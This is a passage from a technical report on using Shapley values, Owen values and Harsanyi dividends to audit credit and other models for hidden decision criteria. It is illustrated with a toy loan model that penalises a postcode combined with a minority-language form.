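Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right way to measure an input's relevance. They distinguish a person's actual attributes from the values entered into the model. Changing an entered value affects only the software, so it requires no theory of how income and postcode affect each other in the world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the interventional one as an easier-to-compute approximation. Janzing and colleagues therefore warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version.

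In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argue that neither version is right in general. They call the interventional version "true to the model" and the conditional one "true to the data", labels that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

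The result of this test was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to the average. The result confirms that interventional scores describe how a model uses its inputs, but it does not show how well they do so for models with interactions.

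The conditional version is useful when an auditor instead wants to know whether decisions follow an attribute that the model does not receive. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from health survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional score of zero, as an unused feature should, but a nonzero conditional score, because waist circumference and other inputs carry some of the same information. An auditor could use the conditional score to detect a model that relies on substitutes for an excluded sensitive attribute, but the score does not identify the substitute. Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis can also find one.

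Researchers disagree about whether such indirect influence deserves credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that some see crediting it as a strength of the conditional version and others as a paradox. The paper also points out that the conditional version requires a second model of how the features relate to each other, and that errors in this model affect the scores. The interventional version can produce unrealistic records.

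The interventional version is the better starting point for an auditor looking for a hidden decision criterion, because the criterion is a rule the model applies to its inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) introduces a third version that also includes the effects that changing one feature would have on the others. It suits questions about what would happen if people's circumstances changed, but it requires assumptions about cause and effect. Some authors use "interventional" only for this causal version and call the one used here "marginal", so an audit report should give the formula as well as the name.

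### Whom to compare a person with

Even with the interventional version, the auditor has to choose the reference cases. This choice strongly affects the attributions, as the original loan model with its hidden rule shows. Here are the Shapley values for the refused applicant (1,1,1), who scores 55, against four reference cases.

| Reference case (I, P, L) | Its score | Income | Postcode | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
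| (0,0,0) | 50 | 20 | 0 | −15 |
| (0,0,1) | 50 | 20 | −15 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | 65 | 20 | 0 | −30 |
| (1,1,0) | 85 | 0 | 0 | −30 |

Each row correctly divides the difference between two people's scores. The postcode lowers the applicant's score by 15 points compared with someone who also used the minority-language form, and the form lowers it by 30 compared with someone from a flagged postcode. An auditor who tries several reference cases can see that the effect of each feature depends on the other, which no single row shows.

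*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) applies this idea to COMPAS, a system that courts in several US states have used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica alleged that it was biased against Black defendants, but later analyses did not always support this. The makers of COMPAS have not published its code or training data, so Watson trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to imitate its scores for violent risk from age, prior offences, type of charge, race and sex. The data came from about 12,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014.

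Watson looked at the 264 defendants with the highest predicted risk, 94 percent of whom were African American, compared with 60 percent of the whole dataset. Watson used both the usual reference data, which is everyone in the dataset, and a narrower group of 356 defendants whose predicted risk was in the lower half. Like many of the high-risk defendants, those in the narrower group were at most 33 years old and had at least one prior offence. With interventional scores, the gap between the race scores of Black and white defendants was significantly larger against this group than against the whole dataset (t = 3.874, p < 0.001).

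The comparison describes Watson's forest, not COMPAS itself, and a t statistic does not measure how large the difference was in points of risk. But if the forest added a fixed amount for each race, the gap would be the same against any reference group, so a gap that changes suggests that the effect of race in the forest depends on other features.

Watson holds that no reference distribution is better than the others in general, because each suits a different question. For auditing what a model has learned, Watson recommends the version this report calls interventional, even if it creates some impossible records.

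### How the encoding changes a score

Someone has to decide how to represent each feature in a model. Age can be a number or a range, and a dataset can list eight racial categories or merge them into two. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) measured how such routine decisions change the attribution scores. They used US census records from Virginia to predict, in separate tasks, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and whether they have public health insurance.

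For one person in the income data, age was the most important feature, with a score of 0.99. Hwang and colleagues then divided age into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median of its range. The score fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place, although the model was the same, probably because an unusual age stands out less once everyone in the range shares a value.

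Dividing age into ranges moved it by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. The income data have only eight features, so shifts of 20 places are possible only because each category of a feature is ranked as a separate input. Hwang and colleagues also retrained the model for every encoding, so some of the change is real, because a model that receives only a broad age range has less information about age.

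Merging racial categories had an even stronger effect. In the insurance data, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, this time without retraining the model. The scores still added up to the model's original decision in about 98 percent of cases, so an auditor who checks only that they add up would usually miss the change.

When a dataset splits one feature into several inputs, such as the columns "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no", an explanation can divide the credit between them or count the same fact twice. Hwang and colleagues add up the scores of all the race columns to get a total for race. The larger question of how to group related features arises again with Owen values.

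Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover data engineering as well as the model. One way is to treat the encoding as part of the model. The auditor changes the age on the original application, lets the company's software convert it, and records the final output. The score then refers to age itself, not the version of it the company prepared. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), makes clear that an audited party that controls choices like these can make attribution scores look innocent, so the auditor should make these choices.

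### Why retrained copies disagree

Companies retrain their models regularly, and two copies trained on the same data can make nearly identical predictions while relying on different features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this limits what any ranking of correlated features can achieve. They rank features by importance, usually the average absolute Shapley value over many people, and ask for three properties:

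- Faithful: if one feature has a higher importance than another in some copy, the ranking for that copy places it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every copy.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features, without ties.

"Complete" here is unrelated to the property of scores adding up, which is also called completeness. "Faithful" has a narrower meaning than usual because it requires agreement only with a copy's importance scores, even if those scores describe the copy poorly.

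The proof uses two features, say income and postcode, and two copies of a model. Income is more important in one copy and postcode in the other. Suppose a ranking were complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it places one feature above the other, say income above postcode. Because it is stable, it gives the same order for both copies. But to be faithful to the copy in which postcode is more important, it would have to place postcode above income, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking places postcode first.

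The argument depends mainly on the assumption that copies that disagree in this way exist. One example is the pair of models from the start of this section, one using only income and the other only the area. The two models agree on the score of every applicant in the data, so the training data provide no reason to prefer either. Yet the interventional scores for income and area are 10 and 0 in the first model, and 0 and 10 in the second.

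Popular training methods tend to produce such copies. Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), by the same three researchers, argues that whichever correlated feature the first trees happen to use keeps an advantage in later ones. More trees made this worse, and a single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible feature rankings of all the methods tested.

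Conditional scores do not solve the problem. Income and area get equal scores when they match perfectly, but with the 80 percent match, income scores 7 and area 3 for the income model, and the order reverses for the area model, where income scores 3 and area 7. Caraker and colleagues prove that the theorem extends to conditional scores when two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions among the causes. Their experiments are weaker evidence about conditional scores because they used the SHAP package's interventional mode.

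### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 copies of a boosted-tree model on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if the order of at least one pair of correlated features differed in more than 10 percent of the copies. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable. The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for those with 20 or more. Because a single pair can make a dataset unstable, the survey does not show that most of a typical ranking is arbitrary. The datasets also come mainly from a benchmark collection, which may not resemble the data companies use.

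The ranking of two correlated features is unstable only if they also have similar importance. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped order in 48 percent of comparisons, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance swapped in only 2 percent. Data on 32,581 LendingClub loans had three correlated pairs of features, none with an unstable order. Age and length of credit history, for instance, were strongly correlated, but age was about three times as important.

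When both conditions hold, the effect on individuals can be large. In a simulated lending system with five correlated types of income, 43.2 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants would have received a different main reason for refusal from at least one of 25 retrained copies of the model.

The same result applies to audits for proxies. Suppose an auditor flags a model whenever a proxy for a protected attribute ranks above a legitimate feature. Caraker and colleagues prove that if the two are correlated and about equally important, the auditor flags a randomly trained copy with probability of about one half. Two auditors who examine separately trained copies will therefore disagree about half the time, even if both calculate correctly.

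### Averaging copies or auditing one

Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 copies, averaging the importance scores, and reporting a tie when the average difference between two features is too small to distinguish from chance. This gives up what they call completeness to gain stability. In one simulation, the method reduced how often correlated features changed order from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent. In the breast cancer data, their full procedure, which also varies the training settings and selects models that differ from one another, raised a measure of ranking stability from 0.376 to 0.925. Averaging over random seeds alone reached about 0.86, so most of the benefit comes from training the copies independently.

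Averaging over 25 model copies is not always enough. The two measures of tumour size still changed order 29.8 percent of the time. The rate fell to zero with 50 copies, but only 50 were available, so this may reflect comparing the full set with itself. According to the paper's formula, this pair would need about 120. An outside auditor may be unable to train even 25, because that requires the company's training data and software, not just permission to query the model.

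An average over retrained copies describes the training process, but an auditor often has to judge the one model that is making decisions. That model's exact scores are the same every time they are computed, and the theorem does not imply otherwise. If the model relies on a proxy, this affects the applicants it refuses, whatever another copy would have done.

Suppose the lender has deployed the copy that adds 20 points for area A and ignores income. Its interventional scores are 0 for income and 10 for postcode, and changing an applicant's area from A to B lowers the output from 70 to 50. Those results are correct and reproducible. If half of the retrained copies used income and half used the area, the average score would be 5 for each feature. That average would fairly describe the lender's training process, but it would hide the deployed copy's reliance on postcode alone. The finding about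 the deployed copy holds only until the lender retrains the model, and the auditor then has to test it again.

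## Scoring feature groups chosen in advance with Owen values

Retraining a model can change which of two correlated features gets the higher score without changing the pair's combined score. In the lending example where income and area match perfectly, the two together get 10 points in both copies of the model. Scoring features in groups therefore seems to be a remedy for unstable scores. It also seems suited to hidden decision criteria such as the penalty in the loan model, which depends on two features jointly. In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value to players who belong to fixed groups, and many group scores for machine learning models build on this idea.

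### The game between groups

The auditor first partitions the features into groups, so that each feature belongs to exactly one group. Groups then replace single features in the coalitions, and each group joins with all its members or stays out entirely. In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) call this the quotient game. With m groups, the game's table has only 2^m entries, and the ordinary Shapley formula turns them into one score per group.

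Suppose a model subtracts 30 points when features a, b and c are all present and does nothing otherwise. The auditor puts a and b in one group and leaves c on its own. Neither group changes the output alone, so whichever is added second triggers the whole penalty. Averaged over the two orders, each group scores −15.

The Owen value goes on to divide a group's score among its members. For a feature i in a group of g features,

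ω_i = Σ_R Σ_T [ r! (m − r − 1)! / m! ] × [ t! (g − t − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T) ]

Here R runs over all sets of other groups, r is the number of groups in R, and Q contains all the features in those groups. T runs over the subsets of i's group that exclude i, and t is the number of features in T. The first two brackets are Shapley weights, one for the order of the groups and one for the order of features inside a group. The formula gives i's average marginal contribution over all orders that keep each group's features together. Four of the six orders of a, b and c keep a and b together.

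| Order of adding | Change from a | Change from b | Change from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| c, a, b | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| c, b, a | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Owen value) | −7.5 | −7.5 | −15 |

The Shapley value also averages over the two orders with c in the middle, so each feature comes last in two of the six orders and scores −10.

The Owen values of a and b add up to −15, the score of their group as a single player. The sums always match because, when the members of a group are added one after another, their changes add up to the change from adding the whole group at once. Averaging that change over the orders of the groups gives the group's Shapley value. Shapley values for single features don't always add up to the group's score, and those of a and b add up to −20.

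The penalty depends equally on a, b and c, yet c's score is twice that of a or b. As Naudot and colleagues point out, the Owen value violates symmetry, though it satisfies completeness and the null-player property. Unequal scores make sense when a group is a real alliance, such as a political party that votes as one. Features don't form alliances, so the inequality comes only from the auditor's partition. If the auditor had grouped c with a, c would have scored −7.5, so a score for c means little unless the audit report also states the partition.

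Grouping greatly reduces computation. With 20 features in five groups of four, the group scores need 32 coalition values and the Owen values of all 20 features need 1,152, compared with 1,048,576 for exact Shapley values. When that is still too many to compute, *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) estimates the scores from random draws and proves bounds on the error. Each draw picks a set of other groups, a subset of the feature's own group and a reference record, and the method averages the resulting changes in output.

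The drawback of this saving is that Owen values can miss features the model uses, because they ignore every coalition that includes some but not all of the features in each of two groups. Take the groups {a,b} and {c,d} and a model that subtracts 30 points from anyone who has a and c but neither b nor d. Only the coalition {a,c} receives the penalty, and it splits both groups, so all four Owen values are zero. The Shapley values are −2.5 for a and c and 2.5 for b and d, which are small but enough to show that the model uses these features.

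### Three partitions of the loan model

The refused applicant in the loan model scores 55 against a reference score of 50. There are three ways to put two of the features in one group and leave the third alone.

| Partition | Score of the pair | Score of the single feature |
|---|---|---|
| {postcode, form} and {income} | −15 | 20 |
| {income, form} and {postcode} | 5 | 0 |
| {income, postcode} and {form} | 20 | −15 |

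When postcode and form are grouped, adding the pair lowers the score from 50 to 35 if it comes first and from 70 to 55 if it comes after income. The pair's attribution is therefore −15, which correctly points the auditor to those two features.

Grouping income with form hides the rule. The pair adds 20 points if it comes first and subtracts 10 if it comes after the postcode, averaging 5. The postcode's changes, 15 and −15, cancel as before. An auditor would read that income and form slightly helped the applicant and that the postcode had no effect, although the applicant was refused because of the postcode and the form.

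The Owen values of the three features are 20, 0 and −15 under all of these partitions, the same as their Shapley values. They match because the penalty involves only two features, and under any of the partitions each comes before the other in half of the permitted orders. Owen values can differ from Shapley values only when three or more features act jointly. The postcode therefore still scores zero, and any benefit from using Owen values has to come from the group scores, which in this model are just sums of Shapley values.

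Even the score of −15 for postcode and form is weak evidence of a joint rule. Another lender might use the formula 50 + 20I − 15L, which ignores the postcode. It gives this applicant the same 55 points and the same Shapley values, Owen values and group scores under every partition. Naudot and colleagues warn that a group can score high because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually. Here the two models differ only in the coalition table, where the postcode flag alone raises the score to 65 in the original model and leaves it at 50 in the other.

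### Who draws up the partition

A lender could defend either of the first two partitions. The first groups postcode and form as possible proxies for ethnic origin. The second groups income and form because both come from the application, and keeps postcode separate because it describes the area. A lender that preferred the second could give the auditor correct calculations, genuine data and a sensible-sounding partition, and the hidden rule would still not show.

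The auditor should therefore choose the partition and write it down before seeing any scores. Trying several partitions gives more protection, but as features are added there are soon too many to cover. Three features have five possible partitions, including the single group and no grouping, while ten features have 115,975. Naudot and colleagues add that changing the partition changes the game, so scores from different partitions are not directly comparable. The auditor can't rank the −15 for postcode and form against the 5 for income and form. But if the score of a feature's group changes sign when the feature is grouped with different features, as happens with the form, the auditor has a reason to query the model directly.

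### Ways to choose the groups

The simplest way to group features is by subject matter, putting together those that come from the same source or have related meanings, such as all the columns that encode race. Anyone can check such a partition, and the auditor can write it down before running the model. It works well for criteria the auditor already suspects, but a criterion nobody has thought of may combine features from different subjects, as the loan model's penalty does.

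Another way is to group features that depend on each other in the data. Miroshnikov and colleagues measure dependence with the maximal information coefficient, which runs from 0 for independent features to 1 and also detects nonlinear relationships. Their procedure starts with every feature on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups with the strongest average dependence. Cutting the resulting tree at a chosen strength divides the features into groups. They tested the procedure on seven artificial variables in three independent groups. The first group contained a number and noisy versions of its square, sine and half, the second contained one unrelated variable, and the third contained the two coordinates of a noisy circle. The procedure recovered all three groups. With ordinary correlation and the same cut-off, it grouped only the number and its half.

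Grouping features in advance can help because an attribution method may split one effect among many related features. If a dataset records the same quantity in ten nearly identical features, conditional Shapley values give each about a tenth of the credit, and all ten can rank below a less important feature that has no near-duplicates. Scoring the ten as a group combines their credit.

However, dependence between features among applicants is different from a joint effect in the model. If people who use the minority-language form tend to have lower incomes but live in all kinds of postcodes, clustering by dependence groups income with form, which is the partition that hides the penalty.

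Shapley Sets, a method that Torty Sivill and Peter Flach published in 2023, derives the groups from the model instead. It splits the features recursively until no group can be divided further without separating features that have a joint effect. In the loan model, this gives the partition that an auditor would want. Income gets its own group because its effect is the same whatever the other features are, while postcode and form share a group because the postcode's effect changes sign with the form.

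This approach also has limits. For the approved applicant (1,0,1), the coalition table doesn't show the penalty, so the same comparisons would leave all three features separate. Joint effects can also link features in a chain. If the model added a bonus for income combined with the form, the form would link all three features into a single group, whose score would equal the applicant's total difference from the reference case.

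### What grouping does for stability

Miroshnikov and colleagues worked at the American lender Discover Financial Services. US lenders have to tell refused applicants the reasons for a refusal, so it matters to them whether explanations change when a model is retrained. The paper illustrates the problem with a family of models,

f(x) = (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ + x₃

where x₁ and x₂ are two slightly noisy measurements of the same quantity, x₃ is independent of both, and all three average zero. The number α can be anything from 0 to 1. Because x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, all these models make nearly the same predictions.

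The interventional Shapley values of the first two features are (1 + α)x₁ and (1 − α)x₂. For someone with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 11, these values are 10 and 11 when α is 0, but 20 and 0 when α is 1. The group's total changes only slightly, from 21 to 20.

The general result requires the groups to be statistically independent of one another, though features inside a group may depend on each other in any way. Interventional and conditional group scores are then identical, and two models whose predictions are close on average over the data also have group scores that are close on average. Interventional scores for single features have no such guarantee. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that, under some forms of dependence, the difference between two models' scores can be arbitrarily large relative to the difference between their predictions.

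The reason is that the group game replaces whole groups at a time, using values that occurred together in a reference record. If the groups are independent, the resulting queries look like real applicants, so models that agree on real applicants must agree on these queries too. Scoring single features also requires queries with combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the models can disagree on those.

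Those unusual mixtures can be informative for an auditor. The query that distinguished the two lending models was a high-income applicant from area B. This query separates income from area, so a game that treats them as a group never includes it. The group score is stable because it does not depend on which of the two features the model uses, but an auditor looking for a proxy needs to know which one it uses. Computing Owen values inside the group recovers this information, but the scores then differ from copy to copy again.

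Group scores therefore work well for measuring how much a body of related information contributed, without having to declare a tie between its members. They still depend on nearly independent groups, which are hard to form from data about people. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that when groups are weakly dependent, the equality is only approximate. Scores that are close on average can also differ more for a single applicant.

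### Trees of groups in image models

Groups can contain smaller groups, and the Owen calculation then repeats at each level. Image explanations use this because an image has too many pixels for exact Shapley values. The pixels are the features, and a method treats a pixel as absent by painting it grey, for example. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, use trees in which every region T splits into two parts, T₁ and T₂. With Q for the pixels already present, a pixel in T₁ gets

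Ω(Q, T) = ½ Ω(Q, T₁) + ½ Ω(Q ∪ T₂, T₁)

Each part's value is the average of its score when the neighbouring part is absent and its score when that part is present. When a region is not split further, the method divides its effect equally among its pixels.

A feature's position in the tree affects its score. Suppose a 30-point penalty applies only when features a, b, c and d are all present, and the tree first separates d from the rest, then c, then a from b. Each split halves the remaining penalty, so d scores −15, c scores −7.5, and a and b score −3.75 each. All four features have a Shapley value of −7.5.

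Splitting a region takes two new model runs and leaves four smaller calculations, so a balanced tree of depth d needs a(d) = 4a(d − 1) + 2 runs, starting from a(0) = 0. That makes 10 runs for two levels and 170 for four. Reaching single pixels in a 256 by 256 image takes 16 levels and about 2.9 billion runs. ShapBPT therefore uses a fixed budget, between 100 and 1,000 runs in the experiments. It repeatedly splits the region with the highest total score and leaves the others whole. A region whose parts have opposite effects has a total near zero, so the method may never split it.

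SHAP's own image explainer divides an image into smaller and smaller rectangles. ShapBPT instead merges neighbouring regions of similar colour to build its tree, so its regions tend to follow the outlines of objects. Rashid and colleagues compared these two and several other methods on seven image tasks, and ShapBPT did better on most measures. They also had 20 participants each rank explanations for four images. The participants ranked ShapBPT first 51 percent of the time and SHAP's rectangles first 6 percent of the time.

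These results provide little evidence about whether the explanations reveal hidden criteria. Participants ranked how helpful the explanations seemed, without knowing what the model had used. Two of the four automatic measures reward overlap with an outline of the object. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, a correct explanation would score badly on both. One of the seven tasks avoids this problem by using an artificial model that outputs the share of the object's pixels still visible. ShapBPT beat the rectangles there at every budget, but that model sums individual pixels, so it has no joint effects to find.

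The choice of tree matters. In a test on 100 images, leaving colour out of the merging rule reduced the best overlap with the object's outline by 24 percent. The paper explains that it uses "Shapley values" as shorthand for its Owen values. An auditor who receives Shapley values for an image should ask whether the software used a tree and, if so, which one.

### When groups reproduce a model exactly

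Owen values require each feature to belong to one group. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets groups overlap and proves the most favourable theorem about feature groups. The theorem uses two measures of error, insertion and deletion. For a single coalition, the insertion error is the gap between the model's actual change from the reference output and the summed scores of all groups that lie entirely inside the coalition. The total insertion error adds up these gaps over all coalitions. The deletion error instead compares the drop in output when features are removed with the summed scores of all groups that lose a member.

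By the theorem, if a model is a polynomial with m terms, at most m groups are enough to bring both errors to zero. Every feature's reference value is zero here, so a missing feature makes any product that contains it zero. Each term therefore contributes its full value when all its features are present and nothing otherwise. Likewise, a group's score is added to the sum only when all the group's features are present.

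The loan model has three terms besides its constant. The groups {I}, {P} and {P,L}, with scores of 20, 15 and −30, reproduce all eight entries of the refused applicant's table. The postcode, P, belongs to two of these groups, so they do not form a partition.

Scores for single features cannot match this. In the four coalitions without income, the error for the postcode alone plus the error for the form alone, minus the errors for both and for neither, is 30 points whatever scores the auditor chooses. The absolute errors therefore add up to at least 30. The same holds for the four coalitions with income, so the total is at least 60. The Shapley values reach this minimum, since they are off by 15 points in four coalitions. The error comes from scoring features one at a time, so no better formula for single-feature scores would remove it.

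You et al. prove lower bounds of this kind for two families of polynomials. They also report that the error of single-feature scores grows exponentially with the number of features, but this is a conjecture based on curves fitted to computed bounds for 2 to 20 features. The number of coalitions also grows exponentially, and faster than either fitted curve. For a single product of 20 features, the curve gives a total deletion error of about 185,000, which is less than 0.2 per coalition on average.

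However, a small average error does not show that an auditor can trust the scores. The paper also shows that if a model is a single product of all its features, giving every feature a score of zero produces an insertion error in only one coalition, the one with all features present, which represents the person being audited. Scores can therefore have no error in any other coalition and still miss the only rule in the model.

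You et al. describe the difficult features as correlated, but their proofs concern features that the model multiplies together, whether or not those features are correlated in the data. So the theorem does not support grouping features by correlation.

The theorem is also useful for models whose output is by construction a sum of contributions from groups. The Sum-of-Parts method builds such a model from an existing network. One trained component selects groups for each input, the network makes a prediction from each group separately, and another trained component weights the predictions and adds them up. The resulting explanation is exact for the new model at the level of groups, but it does not show what happens inside a group or explain the original network. An auditor who used the method on a lender's deployed model would therefore learn how a replacement works. The experiments covered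 images and text, not lending data.

To use the theorem on an existing model, the auditor would have to know the right groups, which depend on the reference data as well as the model. If the reference case is (0,1,0), an applicant who also has a flagged postcode, the refused applicant's table needs only the groups {I} and {L}, with scores of 20 and −30, and the pair is no longer needed. With 20 features there are 1,048,575 possible groups, and the theorem gives no method for finding the few that matter.

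## Splitting a decision into Harsanyi dividends

If the coalition table is complete, an auditor can calculate which groups of features matter instead of guessing. A formula that John Harsanyi introduced in game theory uses the table to give every possible group a score, called its Harsanyi dividend. The dividend measures the part of the output that appears only when all the features in the group are present together. For the refused applicant, the only groups with nonzero dividends are {I}, {P} and {P,L}, the same three that already reproduced the whole table.

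### From the coalition table to dividends

The dividend of a set S of features is

d(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. For a single feature, this is the change from adding it to the reference case. For a pair, it is the output with both features, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the reference output. These are the refused applicant's dividends.

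| Set | Calculation | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| I | 70 − 50 | 20 |
| P | 65 − 50 | 15 |
| L | 50 − 50 | 0 |
| I, P | 85 − 70 − 65 + 50 | 0 |
| I, L | 70 − 70 − 50 + 50 | 0 |
| P, L | 35 − 65 − 50 + 50 | −30 |
| I, P, L | 55 − 85 − 70 − 35 + 70 + 65 + 50 − 50 | 0 |

The empty set's dividend is the reference score of 50. The two features that trigger the hidden penalty have a joint dividend equal to the full penalty, and calculating it doesn't require choosing a partition. The other lender's formula, 50 + 20I − 15L, gave this applicant the same Owen values and group scores as the loan model, but its dividends are different: 20 for income, −15 for the form and zero for the pair.

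To recover the table, add up the dividends of all sets inside a coalition:

v(S) = Σ_T d(T), over all subsets T of S.

With the flag and the form but no high income, that is 50 + 15 + 0 − 30 = 35. Dividends also explain the Shapley value, which divides each dividend equally among the features in its set:

φ_i = Σ_S d(S) / |S|, over all sets S that contain i.

The postcode gets 15 from its own dividend and −15 from its half of the pair's −30 dividend, for a total of zero. The form gets the other −15. If the auditor instead counts the pair's whole dividend towards the postcode, the postcode gets 15 − 30 = −15, which is its leave-one-out score.

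### Why no other numbers fit

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that dividends are the only numbers that reproduce every masked output in this way. The proof starts with the empty coalition, whose only subset is the empty set, so that set's number must be v(∅). A coalition of one feature adds one unknown, which must be v({i}) − v(∅). Each larger coalition also adds only one unknown, because the numbers for its smaller subsets are already known.

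This argument doesn't depend on the model and would work equally well for a table of random numbers. Dividends are faithful to the table by construction, because they contain the same information in another form.

Ren, Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that the dividends encode a network's "inference logic", and compare how well different methods reproduce the network's outputs on masked inputs. For a five-layer network trained on census data, the mean squared error was 55.6 for Shapley values and about 10⁻¹¹ for dividends. The dividends' error is just rounding error, and would be as small for any other function. The comparison shows how much single-feature scores leave out, but it isn't evidence that dividends describe how the network works.

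Dividends also can't show anything the table leaves out. For the approved applicant (1,0,1), the only nonzero dividend apart from the reference score is 20 for income, so the penalty doesn't appear.

### When one rule becomes several dividends

Each dividend applies only when all the features in its set are present, so a rule that works any other way splits into several dividends. Suppose a lender subtracts 30 points from anyone with the flag, the form or both. The dividends are −30 for the flag, −30 for the form and +30 for the pair. The +30 only stops the penalty from counting twice and is not a bonus for having both. An "any of these" rule over ten features produces 1,023 nonzero dividends.

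Rules with exceptions also split into several dividends. The model that penalises applicants who have a and c but neither b nor d has four: −30 for {a,c}, +30 for {a,b,c}, +30 for {a,c,d} and −30 for all four features.

The dividends also depend on which output the auditor uses. If the auditor of the loan model sees only decisions, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the refused applicant's dividends are 1 for income, 1 for postcode, −1 for postcode and form, and −1 for income and postcode. The income and postcode dividend doesn't correspond to any term in the model. It arises because either feature alone is enough for approval, so the second adds nothing. An auditor who can get the score should use it instead of the decision.

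### The claim that trained networks have few large dividends

A table with ten features has 1,024 dividends, too many for an auditor to read, so the method is useful only if most of them are close to zero. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that this is normal for well-trained networks. Ren, Li and colleagues report that 10 to 100 dividends were usually enough to approximate a network's masked outputs.

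*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof under three conditions. Two of them concern the model's average output, relative to the reference output, over all coalitions of the same size.

- Sets with more than M features have no dividends.
- The average never falls as coalitions get larger.
- The average does not shrink too fast as coalitions get smaller. For m′ features it is at least (m′/m)^p times the average for m features, where p is a constant.

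Under these conditions, the sum of all dividends with k features can grow only roughly as a power of n. This does not directly limit the number of large dividends, because positive and negative ones can cancel. If a fraction η of their total absolute value survives the cancellation, that total equals the absolute value of the sum divided by η. The number of dividends whose absolute value exceeds a cut-off τ is then at most the total divided by τ. The proof does not show that η is large, so the bound is weak whenever most of the dividends cancel.

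The paper tested whether the conditions hold in practice for three language models, using 1,000 sentences with ten words from each as features. The average output rose steadily with coalition size for 85 to 90 percent of sentences. The models had about 29 to 51 large dividends per sentence on average, while the bound allowed 184 to 293. For a network trained on tabular data, the count was 54 and the bound was 229. The measured counts support the claim much better than the theorem does, since a limit of 229 out of 1,024 dividends would still leave many to read.

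The refused applicant's table does not meet the second condition. The average score is 11.7 points above the reference for coalitions of one feature, 13.3 for two, and only 5 for all three. Counting points towards refusal also fails the condition, because the average then falls when the first feature is added. The condition makes sense for image recognition, where covering part of the image removes information and usually makes the model less confident. In lending, the reference case is another applicant, and adding features can push the score either way. The loan model still has few dividends, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

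Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, replace the three conditions with two. The average output must rise with coalition size, and the rise must be smooth. They calculate how many large effects typical sequences of averages allow, and report a level that this count stays below for 95 percent of randomly generated sequences. The level is an estimate of what is usual, so a particular model could exceed it. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) still use the original three conditions and call them common.

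The newer experiments cover image networks, a network for 3D shapes, and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each input had nine or ten features. The average number of large effects ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, and the 100 largest effects reproduced the masked outputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. This is strong evidence that a short list can summarise a small table, but weaker evidence that the list contains every rule. For example, a penalty that requires six of ten features affects only 16 of the 1,024 coalitions, so leaving it out may hardly change the average fit.

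In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with larger tables. They computed all the dividends for three models with about 20 features each: one for breast cancer diagnosis, one for the sentiment of reviews and one for answering questions. A near-perfect fit took a few thousand dividends, which is less than 1 percent of the million or so available but far more than an auditor can check one by one.

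### Fitted effects are not unique

To shorten the list of effects, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted AND and OR terms rather than Harsanyi dividends. An AND term applies when all its features are present, and an OR term applies when at least one is. They then look for the set of effects with the smallest total absolute size that still matches the model's output on every masked input within a small tolerance.

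This fixes the problem with "any of these" rules, which now need only one term. But there are about twice as many possible terms as masked outputs, so the uniqueness theorem no longer applies. The loan model has two explanations that are equally good by this standard.

| Term | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 20 |
| Postcode | 15 | 0 |
| Form | 0 | −15 |
| Postcode AND form | −30 | −15 |
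| Postcode OR form | 0 | 15 |

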